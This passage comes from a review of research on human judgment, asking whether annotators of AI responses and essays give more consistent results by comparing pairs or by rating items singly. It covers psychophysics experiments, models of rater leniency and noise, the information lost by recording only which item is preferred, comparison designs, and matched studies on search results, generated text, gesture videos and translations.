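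Annotators who rate AI responses usually have a harder task, because nobody tells them the correct score after each item. The model assumes that, without this feedback, people use their own last answer in place of the correct one, so each error affects the next judgment. In simulations of the model with ten tones, removing feedback cut the information that answers carried about the tone from 1.23 bits to 0.73. The information they carried about the judge's own previous answer, beyond what the tones explained, rose from 0.05 bits to 0.82. Experiments with people also found that answers depend more on previous answers when there is no feedback.

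### Do people store magnitudes after all?

Most other theories assume that people remember something about absolute size. In exemplar models, the listener remembers each tone with its number and looks for the closest match. In anchor models, she remembers the two ends of the range and places each new tone between them. In modified versions of Thurstone's theory, she remembers the boundaries between one number and the next.

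Scott Brown, Tony Marley and Yves Lacouture defended this side in *Is absolute identification always relative?* (2007). They pointed out that the relative judgment model, with its published settings, predicts poor accuracy after a large jump. If tone 10 follows tone 1, nine answers remain possible, so the random error should be large. But people are unusually accurate after the largest jumps. Brown and his colleagues found other settings that fit these data better, but those settings made wrong predictions elsewhere.

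In *Absolute Identification Is Relative* (2007), Stewart found the same pattern in four data sets from four laboratories and agreed that any theory should explain it. He showed that the original model predicts higher accuracy after large jumps if its settings are fitted to individual trials instead of averages, though it still underestimates the effect. The fit improved when he let the listener use the tone before last as her reference if it was much nearer to the current one. He noted that if a listener can refer to any earlier tone, she has a stock of remembered magnitudes, and the model becomes an exemplar model. He suggested treating relative and exemplar models as opposite ends of a continuum based on how long the memories last.

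A more direct test is to ask people how much items differ. Guest, Adelman and Kent (2016), in *Relative judgement is relatively difficult*, showed 16 students a series of lines of eight lengths and asked how many steps, from 0 to 7, separated each line from the one before. The students were right only 35% of the time when the two lines were identical, and they did no better than chance (12.5%) on the largest jumps.

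The researchers then added each student's estimated jump to the true number of the previous line, which is roughly what the relative judgment model assumes people do. These answers were much less accurate than those of students who identified the lines in the ordinary way, and the usual higher accuracy for the shortest and longest lines disappeared. In a separate task, students saw a line surrounded by all eight lengths and picked the one that matched. Their errors were much more like those in ordinary identification, although the two patterns still differed significantly. This result favours the idea that people match an item against a remembered set.

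Guest and colleagues acknowledged that people might use differences without being able to report them. The feedback was also less useful than in ordinary identification because it gave only the size of the jump, not the line's number. Still, if people rely on the previous line, it is hard to explain why they so often fail to notice when the same line appears again.

The dispute is not settled. Guest and colleagues credit a model called SAMBA with explaining the widest variety of results. SAMBA stores the ends of the range. To explain how well people do with repeated items, however, its designers had to let the previous item replace one of the ends on some trials, 62.5% of them in one data set. Johansson and Ulrich's model of how people identify two levels of brightness or loudness also relies on stored memories. The evidence clearly rules out only the view that judgments are completely independent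 of earlier items, which neither side holds.

### Laming's stronger claim

Donald Laming, a Cambridge psychologist, goes further than Stewart and colleagues. In a 2004 book that advocates of comparative judgement often cite, he wrote that all judgments are comparisons of one thing with another. *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* points out that he also called these judgments "little better than ordinal", a qualification that people who quote him usually omit. He meant that people can say which of two things is greater, but not reliably by how much.

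Laming's 2023 experiment tests both halves of the claim. Four observers judged the loudness of ten tones, with 3,000 trials in each of three conditions: assigning any number they liked, identifying the tones without feedback, and identifying them with feedback. Laming looked at how strongly successive answers were correlated, for example whether an observer who heard tone 5 twice in a row and called it 6 the first time was likely to answer too high the second time as well.

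When a tone was repeated without feedback, successive answers had a correlation of between 0.52 and 0.74, depending on the observer. When the next tone was far from the last, the correlation largely disappeared and was sometimes negative. Laming infers from the high correlations that observers used their last answer as a reference point, and from the decline that they could not measure the difference between the tones. An observer who could measure it accurately would carry the full error in her last answer into the next, however far apart the tones were. In his account, observers judge only whether the new tone is greater than, less than or about the same as the last, and the numbers they give to the difference become more erratic as it grows.

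This fits the poor performance of Guest's students. Laming accepts that their result may count against Stewart and colleagues' version of relative judgment, but he does not think it counts against his own. He concedes that four observers are few, and they differed considerably from one another.

For pairwise comparison, the difference between direction and distance matters more than which theory of memory is right. Stewart's students almost always knew whether a tone was higher or lower than the last, while Guest's students did badly at saying how far apart two lines were. An annotator who picks the better of two responses reports only a direction. If she must also choose between "better" and "much better", as in some of the comparison tasks described earlier, she reports a distance too, and there is little reason to expect the distance to be as stable as the choice.

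### From tones to texts

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to essays and AI responses, because the tones in these experiments varied in only one respect, while texts vary in many. Miller also described an experiment in which listeners rated tones on six attributes at once, including pitch, loudness and duration, and transmitted 7.2 bits, equivalent to about 150 categories. People can clearly tell more than five texts apart. But 7.2 bits is only 1.2 bits per attribute, little more than a distinction between high and low, and an annotator who gives one overall score still has to combine everything she has noticed into a single dimension.

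The puzzle also depends on neighbouring items being easy to tell apart in a pair. Well-spaced tones are easy to tell apart, but two competent answers to the same question often are not. If annotators can hardly decide which response is better, comparison loses much of the advantage it has with tones. The laboratory results therefore give a reason to expect choices to be steadier than scores, but they do not show how much steadier for a given kind of text.

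Sequence effects seem more likely to transfer, since annotators also score responses one after another. Laming expects these effects in exam marking, medical screening and peer review, where he thinks standards will shift because each judgment serves as the reference for the next. His experiment used only tones, so he is extrapolating to these settings. A developer could test for sequence effects cheaply by giving annotators the same responses in different orders and checking whether each score depends on the preceding item.

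Comparison also has a memory problem. Listeners' memory for the pitch of a tone fades quickly as the gap before the second tone lengthens, and a similar tone in between makes it worse. Examiners comparing two long texts read them minutes apart, with much similar material in between. They may then fall back on an internal standard, as Bramley feared, and he also suggested that features of the first script might affect how they read the second. An internal standard could still be a good one. Listeners forgot little of a reference tone when experimenters used the same one throughout, and an experienced examiner may have a similarly firm idea of a passing essay. But the evidence from pairs of tones does not cover an examiner who judges each script against that idea.

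We can't tell from judging times which of these happens. *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* cites a study in which the faster half of a group took an average of 3 minutes 15 seconds to compare two pieces of primary school writing, while marking such scripts in detail takes an estimated 15 to 20 minutes. In another study, judges compared reports of experiments in 33 seconds, while marking one took 51 seconds. Judges this quick may be holding two overall impressions side by side, or they may be skimming. Some evidence suggests that fast judges are no less accurate than slow ones, but few researchers have studied this.

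Thurstone and Laming, the two psychologists whom advocates of comparative judgement usually cite, disagreed about why people's choices vary. Thurstone traced the variability to the impressions the items make. Laming attributed it to the judge's shifting reference point, concluded that it cannot yield a scale of distances, and wrote that Thurstone's Case V is "better abandoned". An exam board that fits a model like Case V to its judges' choices therefore cannot consistently cite Laming in support of the resulting distances. *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* notes that Laming also did not think people compare well without an objective basis. He warned that they are then open to the slightest suggestion from others, and he used his research to argue that exams should contain only questions that examiners can mark objectively.

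Alastair Pollitt, who helped bring comparative judgement into English exams, has answered that the method does not need Thurstone's psychological theory because it works in many settings that do not meet Thurstone's conditions. That defence is reasonable, but it means dropping the psychological argument and relying on results with real exam scripts.

If Laming is right, an annotator who scores a response by itself still compares it with something, perhaps the last response she read or a remembered example of a good one. The researcher can't see what that is, and it may change from one item to the next. In a pairwise task, the researcher chooses what the response is compared with and shows every annotator the same pair.

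## Which errors does a comparison cancel, and what does it cost in information?

Some annotators score more strictly than others. A pairwise comparison avoids this problem by having one person judge both items, but it records only which item is better, not by how much. A simple model of rating errors shows when comparisons give more precise results than ratings.

### The parts of a score

Statisticians often treat a score as a sum:

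score = latent quality + leniency + momentary noise

An annotator's leniency is the same for every item she rates, but momentary noise changes with each rating. If leniency has variance t² across annotators and the noise has variance s², a randomly chosen annotator's score measures the item's quality with error variance s² + t².

Suppose response A has a latent quality of 5.0 and response B has 4.6. A strict annotator takes off a point and a lenient annotator adds one. If the strict annotator rates A and the lenient one rates B, the scores are 4.0 and 5.6, and B looks better by 1.6 points. If either annotator rates both responses, A scores 0.4 points higher.

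Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, fitted this model to about 6,000 reviewer scores for papers submitted to NeurIPS 2014, a machine learning conference. The variance was 1.28 for the papers' shared quality, 0.24 for reviewers' leniency and 1.27 for the remainder. Leniency therefore accounted for only about 16% of the variance not due to shared quality.

Because a reviewer scored each paper only once, the remainder includes any lasting opinion she had of that paper as well as momentary fluctuations. A reviewer who finds a paper's topic dull will mark the paper down and will also tend to choose other papers over it, so this error affects both ratings and comparisons. In the calculations below, s² includes both lasting opinions and momentary fluctuations.

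### Which parts drop out

Annotators also differ in how widely they spread their scores, and their standards can shift during a session. All of them may share a bias, such as a liking for long answers. A fuller model is

score = leniency + drift + stretch × (latent quality + shared bias + momentary noise)

Zhao and colleagues found that their experts differed widely in leniency and stretch. The experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, and the share of paintings they gave an extreme score (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) cites evidence that people's rating habits also drift over time.

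When one annotator judges two items at the same moment, leniency and drift affect both equally and cancel in the difference. (A generous mood that raises both impressions is one source of Thurstone's positive correlation r.) Stretch multiplies the difference by a positive number, so it cannot change which item is ahead, but the rest of the error remains.

| Source of error | Two people rate one item each | One person's two ratings, subtracted | One person chooses |
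|---|---|---|---|
| Leniency | stays | cancels | cancels |
| Drift | stays | cancels if the ratings are close in time | cancels |
| Stretch | stays | stays | cannot change the choice |
| Momentary noise | stays | stays | stays |
| Opinion of one item | stays | stays | stays |
| Bias that everyone shares | stays | stays | stays |

*Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) contains a clear example of a bias that comparison does not cancel. Participants at NeurIPS 2022 rated the quality of reviews on a seven-point scale, and some were authors rating the reviews of their own papers. The researchers found 418 pairs in which an author had rated one review that recommended accepting her paper and one that recommended rejecting it. The reviews in each pair were similar in length and had received similar scores from other people. Authors scored the favourable review higher about 82% of the time, counting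 ties as half, and by 1.41 points on average.

Each author rated both reviews, so differences in leniency cannot explain the gap. Asking authors to choose the better review would presumably have produced the same preference. People in the experiment also gave higher ratings to needlessly lengthened reviews, another bias that comparison would not remove.

Comparison tasks also introduce their own response biases. In Zhao and colleagues' pairwise task, individual experts chose the painting labelled A in 52.8% to 70.0% of comparisons. If the labels were assigned at random, a rate of 70% suggests a bias towards one side. Showing each pair in both orders lets a researcher detect this bias and average it out. The share of ties ranged from zero to 25.7%, and experts who called more ties agreed less with the group.

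### Ratings can cancel leniency too

A comparison cancels an annotator's leniency because the same person judges both items. A researcher can also cancel it with ratings by having each annotator rate both items and subtracting one score from the other. The difference still depends on how widely the annotator spreads her scores.

If annotators rate different but overlapping sets of items, a statistical model can estimate each person's leniency and remove it. *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments* (2020) does this for video quality. Its model estimates a bias and a level of inconsistency for each viewer, so it can give an inconsistent viewer's scores less weight instead of excluding them. The biases must average zero, because raising every bias by a point and lowering every video's quality by a point would fit the scores equally well. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies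 a related method, the many-facet Rasch model, to judgments of hate speech, estimating each rater's severity separately from the hatefulness of the comments.

These corrections need enough scores from each person. John Langford, program chair of the machine learning conference ICML in 2012, tried adjusting for differences between reviewers and "generally found it significantly harmful" (quoted in Wang and Shah, 2018, *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*).

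The NeurIPS figures show how that can happen. The simplest correction subtracts the average of a reviewer's other scores from each of her scores. That average reflects both her leniency and the quality of the papers she received. With *k* other papers, the correction removes the variance due to leniency, 0.24, but adds an error with variance (1.28 + 1.27)/*k*. It therefore helps only if she has scored at least 11 other papers. NeurIPS reviewers scored about four papers each, which leaves about three others, so the correction would add a variance of about 0.85, more than three times what it removes.

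Cortes and Lawrence's model reduces this problem by assuming that most reviewers are close to average, so it makes only a small correction for a reviewer with few scores. For an annotator who has scored 100 other responses, even the simple correction would add a variance of only about 0.03. Comparison therefore helps most when each person supplies only a few judgments.

### The cost of recording only the direction

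Suppose *n* people each compare A with B, which are nearly equal in quality, and a researcher wants to estimate the difference in quality. We can derive the precision of this estimate from Thurstone's model in four steps.

1. As in Case V, the difference between each person's two impressions has a standard deviation of √2 × s, or 1.41s.
2. Near an even split, the estimated gap is about 3.54s times the distance of A's share of the choices from one half. (This is 1.41s divided by 0.399, the height of the normal curve at its centre.)
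3. A share based on *n* choices has a variance of 0.25/n.
4. The variance of the estimated gap is therefore 3.54² × 0.25 × s²/n, or about 3.14 s²/n. The exact multiplier is π.

If the same people had rated both responses and the researcher had subtracted their scores, the variance would have been 2s²/n. Recording only which response each person preferred makes the variance 57% larger, so a researcher needs about 157 choices to match 100 pairs of ratings. When the same person judges both items and momentary noise is the same in both formats, ratings are always more precise than choices.

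Now suppose that *n* people rate A and a different *n* people rate B. This takes the same amount of reading as *n* comparisons, because annotators read 2*n* responses either way. Leniency no longer cancels, and the variance of the estimated gap is 2(s² + t²)/n. Comparisons are more precise when

3.14 s² < 2(s² + t²), or t² > 0.57 s²

With *n* = 100 and s equal to one point, the typical error in estimating the gap from comparisons would be 0.18 points. If the same 100 people rated both responses, it would be 0.14. If 200 people each rated one response, it would be 0.15 if t² were 0.2, and 0.20 if t² were 1.

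The calculation assumes that annotators can give scores as fine-grained as their impressions. Rounding to whole points adds a variance of about 0.08 to each score, which makes little difference when s is one point. Thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings lose much more precision. Even if the dividing line falls exactly at the two items, the variance from separate raters is 3.14(s² + t²)/n, so comparisons are more precise whenever leniency varies at all.

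### How much do annotators differ in leniency?

The values of t²/s² from real ratings fall below the break-even point. In the NeurIPS 2014 data, the ratio is 0.24/1.27, or 0.19. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, it is about 0.3 for most kinds of participant and 0.53 for authors judging reviews of their own papers. In *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026), 100 people each rated about 17 generated case descriptions. Differences in baseline strictness made up about 8% of the residual variance, so the ratio is about 0.09.

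Separate ratings would have estimated a small gap between two items more precisely than comparisons in all these cases if choosing and rating were equally noisy, but the noise may well differ. Shah and colleagues found that online workers' direct choices usually contained fewer errors than choices derived from scores. Comparisons become more precise once their noise variance is 24% lower than that of ratings if the leniency ratio is 0.19, or 31% lower if it is 0.09.

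The fitted models also include stretch and drift in the remainder, although a comparison would cancel them. If these errors are large, the published ratios understate the advantage of comparing. Some experts in Zhao and colleagues' data gave extreme scores eight times as often as others, which suggests that stretch can be large.

### More than two items

The 0.57 threshold applies to two items, as when developers collect two responses to a prompt. With more items, comparisons have another disadvantage. A rating places an item on a scale common to the whole batch, while a comparison places it only relative to its partner, whose own quality is uncertain. Goldberger and Rudi (2026) point out in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* that comparisons also contain no information about the items' average quality. That information isn't needed to choose the best items, because raising every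 item's quality by the same amount would leave their order unchanged.

Suppose all the items are nearly equal, researchers compare every pair equally often, and each rating comes from a different person. The same calculation then gives the values of t²/s² above which comparisons are more precise:

| Number of items | Equal number of items read | Equal number of judgments |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.57 | always more precise |
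| 10 | 1.83 | 0.41 |
| Very many | 2.14 | 0.57 |

The middle column allows two ratings for each comparison, which is fairer for long responses, where reading takes most of the time. The last column allows one, which suits tasks where looking at a second item takes almost no extra time, such as choosing between two images. A researcher therefore needs to know how long each kind of judgment takes as well as how noisy it is.

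### Lopsided pairs

As Thurstone's equation implies, choices reveal little about the size of a gap when nearly everyone prefers the same item. The variance of the estimated gap rises steeply with the share choosing the better item:

| Share choosing the better item | Variance of the estimated gap, in units of s²/n |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.1 |
| 84% | 4.6 |
| 98% | 15 |
| 99.9% | 137 |

When 98% of choices favor one item, a researcher needs nearly five times as many choices to estimate the gap between the items with the same precision as when choices split evenly. The variance of ratings does not depend on the gap, so ratings avoid this problem unless scores reach the end of the scale. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove more generally that the worst-case error of estimates from comparisons grows without limit if the gaps between items can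 be arbitrarily wide.

A researcher who wants only the order loses much less information, since a few choices settle which item in a lopsided pair is better. But knowing which is better may not be useful. Goldberger and Rudi give the example of someone looking for the best few candidates who happens to compare the two worst. Even a clear result would hardly help. One hundred candidates form 4,950 pairs, and nobody knows which are worth comparing before any judgments come in.

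### Do comparisons scale worse than ratings?

Shah and colleagues' main theorem from 2014 shows that comparisons need not become inefficient for large collections, even though the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of items. The theorem concerns minimax risk, which is the error of the best possible estimation method under the least favourable set of true qualities.

Suppose there are *d* items and a large number *n* of judgments. If annotators score every item equally often and the noise in a score has variance σc², the average squared error per item is

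σc² × d/n

If they compare every pair equally often instead, and the noise in a comparison has variance σo², the error lies between

0.0008κ × σo² × d/n and (5/κ²) × σo² × d/n

Here κ measures how lopsided the pairs can be. It is the probability that the better item wins the most lopsided pair the model allows, times the probability that it loses. κ is 0.25, its maximum, if that pair splits evenly, and about 0.02 if it splits 98 to 2.

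Both errors are proportional to d/n. In either format, keeping the same accuracy per item when going from 50 items to 100 takes about twice as many judgments, although the number of pairs roughly quadruples. Which format is better therefore depends on the two noise levels and the range of qualities, not on the number of items.

The theorem also shows that ratings can be worse than comparisons, even though a researcher can always turn two scores into a choice. That choice may be less accurate than one the annotator makes directly. Shah and colleagues argue that people do not compare two items by scoring each and subtracting, so the two kinds of choice can contain different amounts of noise.

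The theorem's bounds, however, are too wide to locate the break-even point. Even with κ at 0.25, the multiplier for comparisons could be anything from 0.0002 to 80. If the most lopsided pair splits 98 to 2, the range is from about 0.00002 to 10,000. Comparisons are certain to be better only if their noise is far lower than that of ratings, and in most realistic cases the bounds don't settle which method is better. According to the 2015 paper, finding the exact boundary would require tighter bounds. The calculation for nearly equal items gives a definite multiplier, about 0.79 when there are many items, but it applies only to that case.

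The theorem also assumes that every score has independent noise, with no separate term for leniency. This is reasonable if each score comes from a different person, in which case σc² is s² + t². If one person scores many items, her leniency affects them all in the same way and doesn't cause errors in their order. Shah and colleagues recommend estimating both noise levels before choosing a format, using a pilot that collects a few judgments in each format on items whose true values are known. That is harder for essays or chatbot responses, which have no known true values.

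### Choosing which pairs to compare

Comparisons can place all the items on one scale only if they connect every item to the others, directly or through other items. If annotators compare A with B and C with D but never compare across the two pairs, A could be better than both C and D or worse than both. A single comparison of B with C would connect the pairs. If A beat B and C beat D, a win for B over C also raises the estimate for A and lowers the estimate for D, as Goldberger and Rudi describe.

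A connected design can still give imprecise estimates. Suppose ten items are nearly equal and a researcher can collect 900 comparisons. If she arranges the items in a chain and compares each with its neighbour 100 times, she has to estimate the gap between the two ends by adding nine estimated gaps, each with its own error, and the variance is 0.28 s². If she compares all 45 pairs 20 times each, the variance is 0.03 s², a ninth as large. A star design, which compares one central item with each of the others 100 times, gives 0.06 s² for the gap between two items that are not at the centre.

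Shah and colleagues (2015) prove similar results for large collections. Comparing all pairs and using a star both give the best possible rate of improvement. A chain is worse. A design with two well-connected groups joined by a single pair is also worse, because every estimate of the difference between the groups depends on that pair. Comparing all pairs soon becomes impractical because 1,000 items form 499,500 pairs. A sparse network can achieve the same rate if no large group is weakly connected to the rest. With ten partners for each item, it would need only 5,000 different pairs.

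The researchers tested five designs on three tasks: estimating the areas of circles, people's ages and the distances between cities. For each task, they randomly assigned 140 online workers to the designs. They then estimated the true values from the choices of five workers at a time. Comparing all pairs generally gave the smallest errors and the chain gave the largest, as the theory predicts.

Comparing similar items gives the most information about small gaps, but a design that compares only neighbours links distant items only through a chain of comparisons. The best design therefore includes some comparisons between more distant items, even though each gives less information about the gap between them.

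Training data for reward models is usually disconnected, because annotators compare responses to the same prompt. They don't compare an answer about stale bread with one about tax returns, so only the features that responses share can connect them. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves a guarantee for the fraction of pairs that a model trained on choices will order correctly. This guarantee weakens as the comparisons become less connected.

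### Scores from people with unknown scales

The calculations so far assume that annotators' scales differ in simple ways. Wang and Shah argue that real differences are often much more complicated. For example, one reviewer's 0.2 and 0.3 might mean the same as another's 0.1 and 0.9. They prove that even if nothing is known about people's scales, each person's scores contain useful information beyond their order, contrary to what many researchers have concluded.

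In the simplest case, there are two items and two reviewers, and each reviewer scores one item, assigned at random. Each reviewer may distort the scale in any way that still gives a better item a higher score. Neither reviewer has scored both items, so there are no individual rankings, and a method based on rankings can only guess, which makes it right half the time.

Choosing the item with the higher score does not reliably do better than guessing. If one reviewer always gives higher scores than the other, the item she receives will always appear better, and because the items are assigned at random, that choice will be right half the time. Wang and Shah prove that no fixed rule does better than guessing for every possible pair of scales.

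A rule with some randomness does. It usually picks the item with the higher score, and the wider the gap between the scores, the more likely it is to do so. One version uses

P(pick the item with the higher score) = ½ × (1 + gap / (1 + gap))

Suppose A's true quality is 0.8 and B's is 0.3. One reviewer reports true qualities, and the other adds 1 to everything.

- If the honest reviewer gets A, the scores are 0.8 for A and 1.3 for B. The gap is 0.5 in favour of the wrong item, and the rule picks A with probability 0.33.
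- If the honest reviewer gets B, the scores are 1.8 for A and 0.3 for B. The gap is 1.5 in favour of the right item, and the rule picks A with probability 0.80.

On average it is right 57% of the time. The generous reviewer's extra point favours whichever item she receives. The true difference widens the gap between the scores when she has the better item and narrows it when she has the worse one, so the higher-scored item is more likely to be the better one when the gap is wide. The same argument holds for any increasing scales, although the improvement can be very small.

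Wang and Shah extend the method to full rankings. When each reviewer scores two items and every true order is equally likely beforehand, their method is more likely to recover the exact order than any method that uses only the reviewers' rankings. The size of a score therefore contains usable information even when nobody knows how reviewers use the scale.

This protection reduces accuracy if the reviewers are well calibrated. In a simulation with accurate reviewers, the random rule made only about 25% fewer mistakes than guessing, while choosing the higher score would have made none. When one reviewer added a point to every score, the random rule made 9% fewer mistakes than guessing, and choosing the higher score did no better than guessing.

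The result also does not show that researchers should ask for ratings, because it compares scores with rankings derived from those same scores and so leaves out the possibility that people make fewer errors when they compare directly. Wang and Shah limit their claim to careful work such as peer review. They note that people doing quick online tasks may give scores that contradict their own rankings, and that rankings are often faster and easier to provide.

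The method also relies on fine-grained scores. Villemaud and colleagues study the opposite extreme, where each person gives only a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. In their model, everyone agrees on the order of the items and nobody makes mistakes, but each person has her own unknown threshold for approval. Her ratings separate two items only if her threshold falls between them. Differences in leniency cause errors in fine-grained scores, but here they are needed to recover the full order, because if everyone had the same threshold, the ratings could only divide the items into two groups.

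Villemaud and colleagues prove that placing nearly all of *n* items correctly requires a number of people proportional to n², because few people have a threshold that falls between two very similar items. Error-free comparisons can sort all the items with a number of judgments proportional to n log n. For 100 items, ignoring constant factors, that is 10,000 people or fewer than 700 comparisons. A finer rating scale reduces the number of people needed only in proportion to its number of thresholds, so a seven-point scale, with six thresholds, would need about one sixth as many people as a two-point scale, with one.

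Real comparisons do contain errors, though, and they too require many more choices when items are very close. The variance formula for nearly equal items implies that detecting a gap half as wide takes about four times as many choices.

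## What happens when people both compare and rate the same items?

The fairest way to test whether choices are more consistent than scores is to collect both for the same items under otherwise similar conditions, which is called a matched design. Outside exam marking, researchers have done this with items including circles, slogans, search results, translations and paintings. People usually agreed more, or made fewer mistakes, when they compared, but the advantage ranged from very large to none. Its size also depends on whether the researchers allowed the same time and number of judgments for both formats, and on how they handled ties.

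### Questions with right answers

Shah and colleagues ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They randomly assigned the 100 workers on each task to one of two versions. In one, workers answered every question with a number, such as the share of a box that a circle filled or the distance between two US cities. In the other, they saw the questions in pairs and picked the one with the larger answer. The researchers turned the numbers into choices by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger, and counted a tie as half an error.

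| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of image search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Slogans for a product | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
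| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

Slogans and search results have no right answers, so for those two tasks "error" means how often workers disagreed with each other.

Leniency cannot explain these gaps, because each converted choice came from one worker's own numbers. The extra error may come from turning an impression into a number. Workers who estimated distances in miles barely beat random guessing, which would be wrong 50% of the time, while those who compared distances were right five times in six. Rounding probably accounts for part of the difference. If a worker estimates two circles at 20% each, the tie counts as half an error even if she could see which was bigger.

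Extra effort cannot explain the gaps either, since the workers who made comparisons finished sooner on every task. But the times are for whole tasks, and these workers gave only one answer for each pair of questions, so they may have finished sooner partly because they had fewer answers to give.

If all the pairs in a task are equally hard and workers share one underlying order, the error rates imply that comparing cut the noise variance by about 65% for circles and piano notes, 28% for ages, 25% for search results and 12% for slogans. With reviewers as lenient or strict as those at NeurIPS, comparisons would need a cut of about 24% to estimate a small gap more precisely than separate ratings do. This rough calculation suggests that for search results and slogans, the two matters of opinion, the benefit of comparing was close to or below the level needed to make up for the information that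 a choice leaves out.

For three of the tasks, Shah and colleagues also estimated the true values from five workers at a time. Comparisons gave a much smaller squared error than ratings for distances (0.17 against 0.33) and a somewhat smaller one for piano notes (0.44 against 0.51). For spelling mistakes, the errors were about the same (0.36 against 0.35), even though individual comparisons contained fewer mistakes than individual ratings. Their minimax theorem implies that comparisons must be sufficiently less noisy than ratings to give better estimates. Comparisons recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks.

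### Search results and tied ratings

Ties matter more when the rating scale has few points. In *Here or There*, Carterette, Bennett and colleagues (2008) had six Microsoft employees, all experienced at judging web pages, assess the results of 51 searches, with about 12 pages per search. Two people judged each search in each of three formats: giving each page one of five labels from "Bad" to "Perfect", choosing the better of two pages, or choosing the better of two pages with the option of saying it was "definitely" better. Each assessor used all three formats but never saw the same search twice.

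Based on the researchers' figures, two assessors agreed on about 74% of direct choices and 64% of choices inferred from their labels. When choosing directly, assessors could reject a page as bad but couldn't call a pair equal. Labels often tied, and the researchers broke those ties with a simulated coin toss, which assumes that assessors would have agreed on only half of the tied pairs.

The researchers then varied the share of tied pairs on which assessors were assumed to agree. Direct choices still showed significantly more agreement than labels when that share was up to about 70%, but labels did better when it was above 80%. A figure of 80% seems too high, because two pages with the same label are probably closer in quality than most pairs, and assessors agreed on only about three quarters of direct choices even with the easy pairs included. The advantage of direct choices is therefore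 probably real but smaller than ten percentage points.

Assessors took a median of 2.87 seconds to choose between two pages and 6.33 seconds to label one. Familiarity explains some of the difference, since each page appeared in many pairs, but even choices involving a page the assessor had not seen before took only 3.89 seconds. Comparing every pair can still take longer overall. Twelve pages form 66 pairs, which would take about 190 seconds to compare at the median speed, while labelling all twelve pages would take 76. Carterette and colleagues suggested avoiding this with a sorting procedure, which should work because assessors who preferred A to B and B to C also preferred A to C more than 99% of the time.

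The "definitely" option was unreliable. When one assessor definitely preferred a page, the other chose the same page more than 80% of the time, but called it definitely better only 13% to 25% of the time. As with tones and lines, people agreed much more about the direction of a difference than about its size.

### Clarity and fluency

The advantage can also depend on what people are judging. Belz and Kow (2010), in *Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation*, ran three pairs of experiments on text written by computers. In each pair, one group rated single texts and another group compared two. Those comparing moved a slider towards the better text, and moved it further if their preference was stronger, so they gave more information than a simple choice would. Agreement, measured by Kendall's W, was as follows:

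| Texts | Criterion | Comparing | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| References to people in Wikipedia articles | Clarity | 0.717 | 0.543 |
| | Fluency | 0.725 | 0.760 |
| Weather forecasts | Clarity | 0.626 | 0.497 |
| | Readability | 0.542 | 0.533 |
| Descriptions of furniture and faces | Clarity | 0.573 | 0.471 |
| | Fluency | 0.654 | 0.676 |

Comparing texts instead of rating them raised agreement about clarity in all three experiments but hardly affected agreement about fluency, which was slightly higher with ratings in two of them. When people judged some of the Wikipedia texts again, their comparisons were also more self-consistent than their ratings on clarity (0.69 and 0.53) but not on fluency (0.71 and 0.72). Belz and Kow think people find clarity harder to judge on a rating scale. Fluency may be easier because most readers already have a firm idea of good English.

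Only the Wikipedia texts had the same number of judgments in each format, 300. For the weather forecasts, people made 1,210 comparisons and 484 ratings, which probably helped the comparisons. For the descriptions, 28 people made 3,136 comparisons and 8 people made 896 ratings. This difference in group size favors the ratings, because W tends to be higher in small groups. Random rankings give an average W of 0.125 with 8 people but only 0.036 with 28. Converting W to the average correlation between two people's rankings removes this effect, and agreement on fluency is then 0.64 for comparing and 0.63 for rating.

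Ratings keep their small lead on the fluency of the Wikipedia texts. Belz and Kow suggest this may be partly because each comparison in that experiment was between a computer-generated text and the human original, not between two computer-generated texts.

Comparing the descriptions also reduced the effect of differences between judges. Raters used an unnumbered slider so differently that their clarity scores depended more on who was rating than on which computer system was being rated. When people compared descriptions instead, differences between judges had no significant effect on clarity and only a slight one on fluency. Yet the raters had ranked the systems for fluency about as consistently as the people who compared, so most of their disagreement on fluency was about how to use the slider.

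### The same people in both formats

Different people usually did the comparing and the rating in these experiments, but Wolfert, Kucherenko and colleagues (2021), in *To Rate or Not To Rate*, had 100 online participants do both, in random order. The participants watched videos of an animated figure that gestured as it spoke. They judged the same ten pairs of videos twice, once by choosing the more human-like video or calling the two equal, and once by scoring both videos from 1 to 5.

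The intraclass correlation for the average of 12 participants was 0.77 for comparisons and 0.62 for ratings. Weighted kappa, which the researchers used to estimate agreement between individuals, was much lower, at 0.23 for comparisons and 0.14 for ratings. Some of the gap between comparisons and ratings is probably due to some participants rating more leniently than others, because the researchers used a kind of intraclass correlation that requires the scores themselves to match. Converting the scores to choices would have removed that effect.

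Wolfert and colleagues asked participants to both compare and rate pairs of videos, and concluded that neither format was better overall. Both formats led to the same conclusions about which gesture-generating models were better and which differences were large. Participants spent about 25 seconds comparing two videos and 31 seconds rating them. This small difference may come from the design of the web page, which let them play both videos at once only when comparing. Fifty-six percent of participants preferred comparing, which is not significantly different from half.

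### Translations side by side

Ratings can be more reliable when annotators follow a detailed scheme, which makes translation a demanding test for comparisons. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators judge machine translations of news in three formats:

- **One at a time.** The translator sees one translation and marks every error with a type and a severity. A minor error usually costs 1 point and a major error 5.
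- **Side-by-side marking.** She marks errors in the same way, but with two translations of the same text in front of her.
- **Choice only.** She sees both translations and says which is better or much better, or that they are about the same, without marking errors.

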